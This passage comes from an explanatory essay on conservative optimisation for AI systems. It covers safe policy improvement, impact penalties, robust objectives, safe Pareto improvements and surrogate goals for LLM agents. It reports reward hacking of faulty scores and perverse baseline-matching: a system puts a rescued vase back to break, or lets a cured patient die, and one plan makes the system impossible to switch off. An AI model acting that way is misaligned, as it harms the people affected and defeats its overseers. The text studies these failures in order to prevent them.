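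The robot completed its task safely in 47.0% of attempts when it chose the highest-scoring of 75 proposals, compared with 43.8% when it followed a single proposal. Optimising a faulty score therefore improved on the baseline overall, but not in every task. When the robot had to hand over a can of soda, its rate of safe completion fell from 50% with five proposals to 10% with 75, though there were only ten attempts at each setting.

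Khattar and colleagues then had the robot choose at random among the proposals, with higher-scoring ones more likely to be chosen. When the simulator was inaccurate about how strongly the arm would respond, moderate randomness raised the rate of safe completion by about four percentage points compared with always taking the top score. It helped less when the simulator was inaccurate about where objects were. Too much randomness removed most of the gain, and the best amount depended on the type of error. This method lacks the quantiliser's guarantee.

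A safety filter had a similar weakness. It blocked every movement that the faulty simulator predicted would be unsafe, but it missed 95 unsafe movements with five proposals and 161 with 75. No filter that relies only on the simulator's predictions could have caught them.

### Safe policy improvement

Safe policy improvement starts from a policy that people already follow and changes it only where there is enough evidence. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes a method that needs the current policy and a record of past decisions and their results. If the record contains too few examples of an action in a given situation, the new policy takes that action exactly as often as the old one did. Among the actions with enough examples, it can switch to whichever worked best.

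Suppose doctors have treated 1,000 similar patients with three drugs, and the designers require at least 100 examples of a drug's use before changing how often doctors use it.

| Drug | Patients | Recovered | Share under old policy | Share under new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | 50% | 60% | 0% |
| B | 390 | 60% | 39% | 99% |
| C | 10 | 80% | 1% | 1% |

If these recovery rates are accurate, the new policy raises overall recovery from 54.2% to 60.2%. Giving everyone drug C might raise it to 80%, but eight recoveries in ten patients could easily be luck. The method gives up that possible gain and never selects a drug that the doctors haven't used.

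The guarantee has the form

value of new policy ≥ value of old policy − ζ, with probability at least 1 − δ

Here ζ is a small permitted loss and δ is a small chance of failure, so "safe" means that the new policy is unlikely to be much worse, but it could still be slightly worse.

Laroche and colleagues tested the method on small grid worlds, randomly generated decision problems and a simulated navigation task. On the random problems, it was safer than existing methods and performed better on average. These methods assumed the designers knew the old policy exactly. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) addresses cases where they have to estimate it from the record. It also describes a less restrictive version of the method that found better policies but had a looser guarantee.

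A country has only one history, and its circumstances never repeat exactly, whereas a hospital or a delivery company may have thousands of comparable records. The record is also of little use for predicting the future if people change their behaviour in response to the new policy. And the guarantee covers only the outcome in the record. A new policy could be almost certain to raise household income, for example, without being likely to raise W.

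### Impact penalties

An impact penalty discourages a system from changing the world more than its task requires. The system maximises

(task reward) − β · (distance from a baseline)

where a larger β makes it more cautious. The baseline could be the present state, the default path or something else, and Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, showed that a bad choice can make the system behave perversely.

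In one of their simulated worlds, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, while the system has an unrelated task. If the baseline is the starting state, the system has a reason to take the sushi off the belt, because nobody can restore it once the customer has eaten it. A system that used today's society as its baseline would similarly have a reason to stop people from making permanent changes.

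In another world, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and break, and the system earns a reward for rescuing it. Suppose the baseline is what would have happened if the system had never acted. The vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the system puts the vase back on the belt. A medical system with this baseline might cure a patient, collect its reward and then have a reason to let her die.

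The third baseline is what would happen if the system skipped only its latest action. Once it has rescued the vase, doing nothing leaves the vase intact, so the system faces no further penalty and has no reason to put the vase back.

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes it from the customer | Leaves the rescued vase alone |
| Inaction from the start | Leaves it alone | Puts it back to break |
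| Inaction at each step | Leaves it alone | Leaves the rescued vase alone |

Inaction at each step needs one further correction. If the system puts a vase on the belt, the vase doesn't break immediately, so the system has to compare how the future would unfold with and without its latest action.

Designers also have to choose a measure of distance. If the penalty depends only on whether the system can return to the baseline, breaking one vase is penalised as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues instead used the average loss in the system's ability to reach other situations. If the system could have reached 100 situations, an action that leaves it able to reach 90 gets a penalty of 0.1, and one that leaves it able to reach only 20 gets 0.8. Combined with a baseline of inaction at each step, this measure avoided the bad behaviour in their tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human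 Value on Altruism* (2025) uses the same baseline and penalises only negative changes, so the penalty doesn't discourage improvements.

Even a well-chosen penalty doesn't guarantee improvement. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that research on side effects uses a baseline to measure and limit impact, not to judge how well the system performs. Limiting impact can still allow small changes that are harmful and discourage large ones that are very good. For example, eradicating a disease is irreversible, so a penalty for irreversible change could discourage it.

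If β is high enough, the system does nothing. Marklund and colleagues show that some lower β can beat the baseline, but not how to find it. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts the penalty automatically, raising it after each harmful action and lowering it slightly after each harmless one. With a target of 5% harmful actions, one harmful action raises the penalty by as much as 19 harmless ones lower it. In tests on programming tasks and text-based games, the rate of harmful actions closely matched the target. But the method works only if somebody notices each harm, and it responds only after the harm has happened.

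Some developers penalise a system for departing from a trusted policy rather than from a state of the world. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) explains that staying close to a mediocre policy limits how good the result can be, but weakening the penalty lets the system exploit errors in its objective. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, adds that optimising an unreliable score less strongly doesn't make it reliable.

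Designers could also consider how badly a plan might turn out if the score were wrong. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains systems to do as well as possible under the worst plausible version of the true objective, and reports better worst-case performance than earlier methods achieved.

A variant of this idea gives a guarantee. Suppose designers know that W is one of two measures. Plan X would gain 10 on the first measure and lose 5 on the second, while plan Y would gain 2 on the first and 1 on the second. A system that maximises its smallest possible gain over the default path chooses Y, and gains at least 1. It can't do worse than the default path, because it can always choose that path, for a gain of 0. If the two measures are equally likely, though, X would gain more on average (2.5 against 1.5). The guarantee fails if neither measure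 is correct, or if the system mispredicts what its plan will do.

Doing nothing may not be a safe baseline for a system that runs much of society. If the system controls the electricity grid, skipping one step could cause a blackout, and keeping the power on would then count as a large impact.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Other methods apply when people with conflicting aims appoint representatives, which may be AI systems, to bargain for them. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) looked for ways to change the representatives' instructions so that nobody would do worse than under the original instructions, however the bargaining would have gone.

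*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) gives the example of two countries that both claim a seaway opened by melting ice. Each can send its navy or make a diplomatic announcement. If both send their navies, they go to war. A compromise would be better than war, but neither country will accept a compromise if each expects the other to back down.

Their solution doesn't require the countries to agree about what would happen. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) illustrates it with a numerical example. Two players, here called Ana and Ben, can each dare or swerve. Ben can also concede, which would give Ana 8 and him 0, but he never would, because swerving is always better for him.

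Ana and Ben each agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and promise to act according to the two slips. If Ana writes "dare" and Ben writes "swerve", Ben concedes and Ana pays him 3, leaving her with 5 and him with 3. If both write "dare", a lottery decides whether they clash or both swerve.

| Choices (Ana, Ben) | Original result | Result with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
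| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new number is half the old one plus 2.5. The agreement therefore preserves the relative size of every risk and reward, so Ana and Ben should write down whatever they would otherwise have done. If they do, neither can end up worse off. The guarantee assumes that they do this, and that nobody chooses an option that is always worse for them than another. Real leaders might take more risks once a clash meant losing only 2 instead of 9.

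Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested how often such agreements exist in 350,000 randomly generated two-player games. Changing the representatives' instructions could produce an agreement in 6.4% of games. Agreements based on slips of paper existed in 9.0% of games, or 46.3% if the players could also pay each other. However, in about 33% of all games, agreements with payments could benefit only one player, so both could gain in only about 13%. Real conflicts also differ from randomly generated games, so these percentages may not apply to them.

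The players can do better by selling a contract to an outsider. They promise always to take the actions with the highest total, even if, according to their slips, they would have fought. In that case, they pay the outsider the difference between the best total and what fighting would have left them. They end up no worse off than if they had fought, and they keep the price the outsider paid for the contract. Such a deal is possible in nearly every game that isn't zero-sum, provided an outsider will buy the contract and all the promises are binding.

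A related method protects people from threats. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend 100 dollars on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the market. Bob can give his AI agent a surrogate goal, so that it cares as much about preventing Alice from burning 100 dollars as about preventing the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. She has the same chance of getting her way, but if the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob's business is unharmed.

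Oesterheld and colleagues tested four ways of giving language models such a goal, using 101 threat scenarios. Simply describing the goal to the model worked poorly. Further training worked best. A close second was having the model translate the new threat into an ordinary one and then respond to the translation. This method also had the fewest side effects, changing the models' behaviour in situations without threats by about 1% to 5%, compared with about 9% for further training. The tests used models that are now several generations old, such as GPT-4, and the models could only give in or refuse. Alice would also have to believe that Bob's agent cared about burnt money.

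*Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) extends the same reasoning to someone who decides which game other people will play. An optimiser that set the rules for companies or governments could sometimes identify safer rules without predicting what anyone would do. Finding them could be difficult, because Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that for some versions of the problem, no known method is fast in every large case.

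"No party does worse" also refers only to the parties in the game. If two companies used such an agreement to end a price war, both would gain and their customers would pay more. An agreement could protect a whole society only if everyone affected were a party and the optimiser knew what each of them wanted.

### Repeated decisions

A guarantee that is reliable for one decision may not hold over many. If each decision a system makes has an independent 1% chance of making things worse, the chance that none of 1,000 decisions makes things worse is about 0.00004.

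W can still rise despite some failures. If 99% of decisions succeed, each success adds 1 unit and each failure takes away 10, then 1,000 decisions add 890 units on average. But suppose one failure in a hundred is a catastrophe that takes away 100,000 units. Over the 1,000 decisions, we would then expect to lose 10,000 units to catastrophes, far more than the successes add.

Testing a plan in villages first can often limit the damage, but not if the plan only works when a whole country adopts it, as with a new currency, or if it makes the system impossible to switch off.
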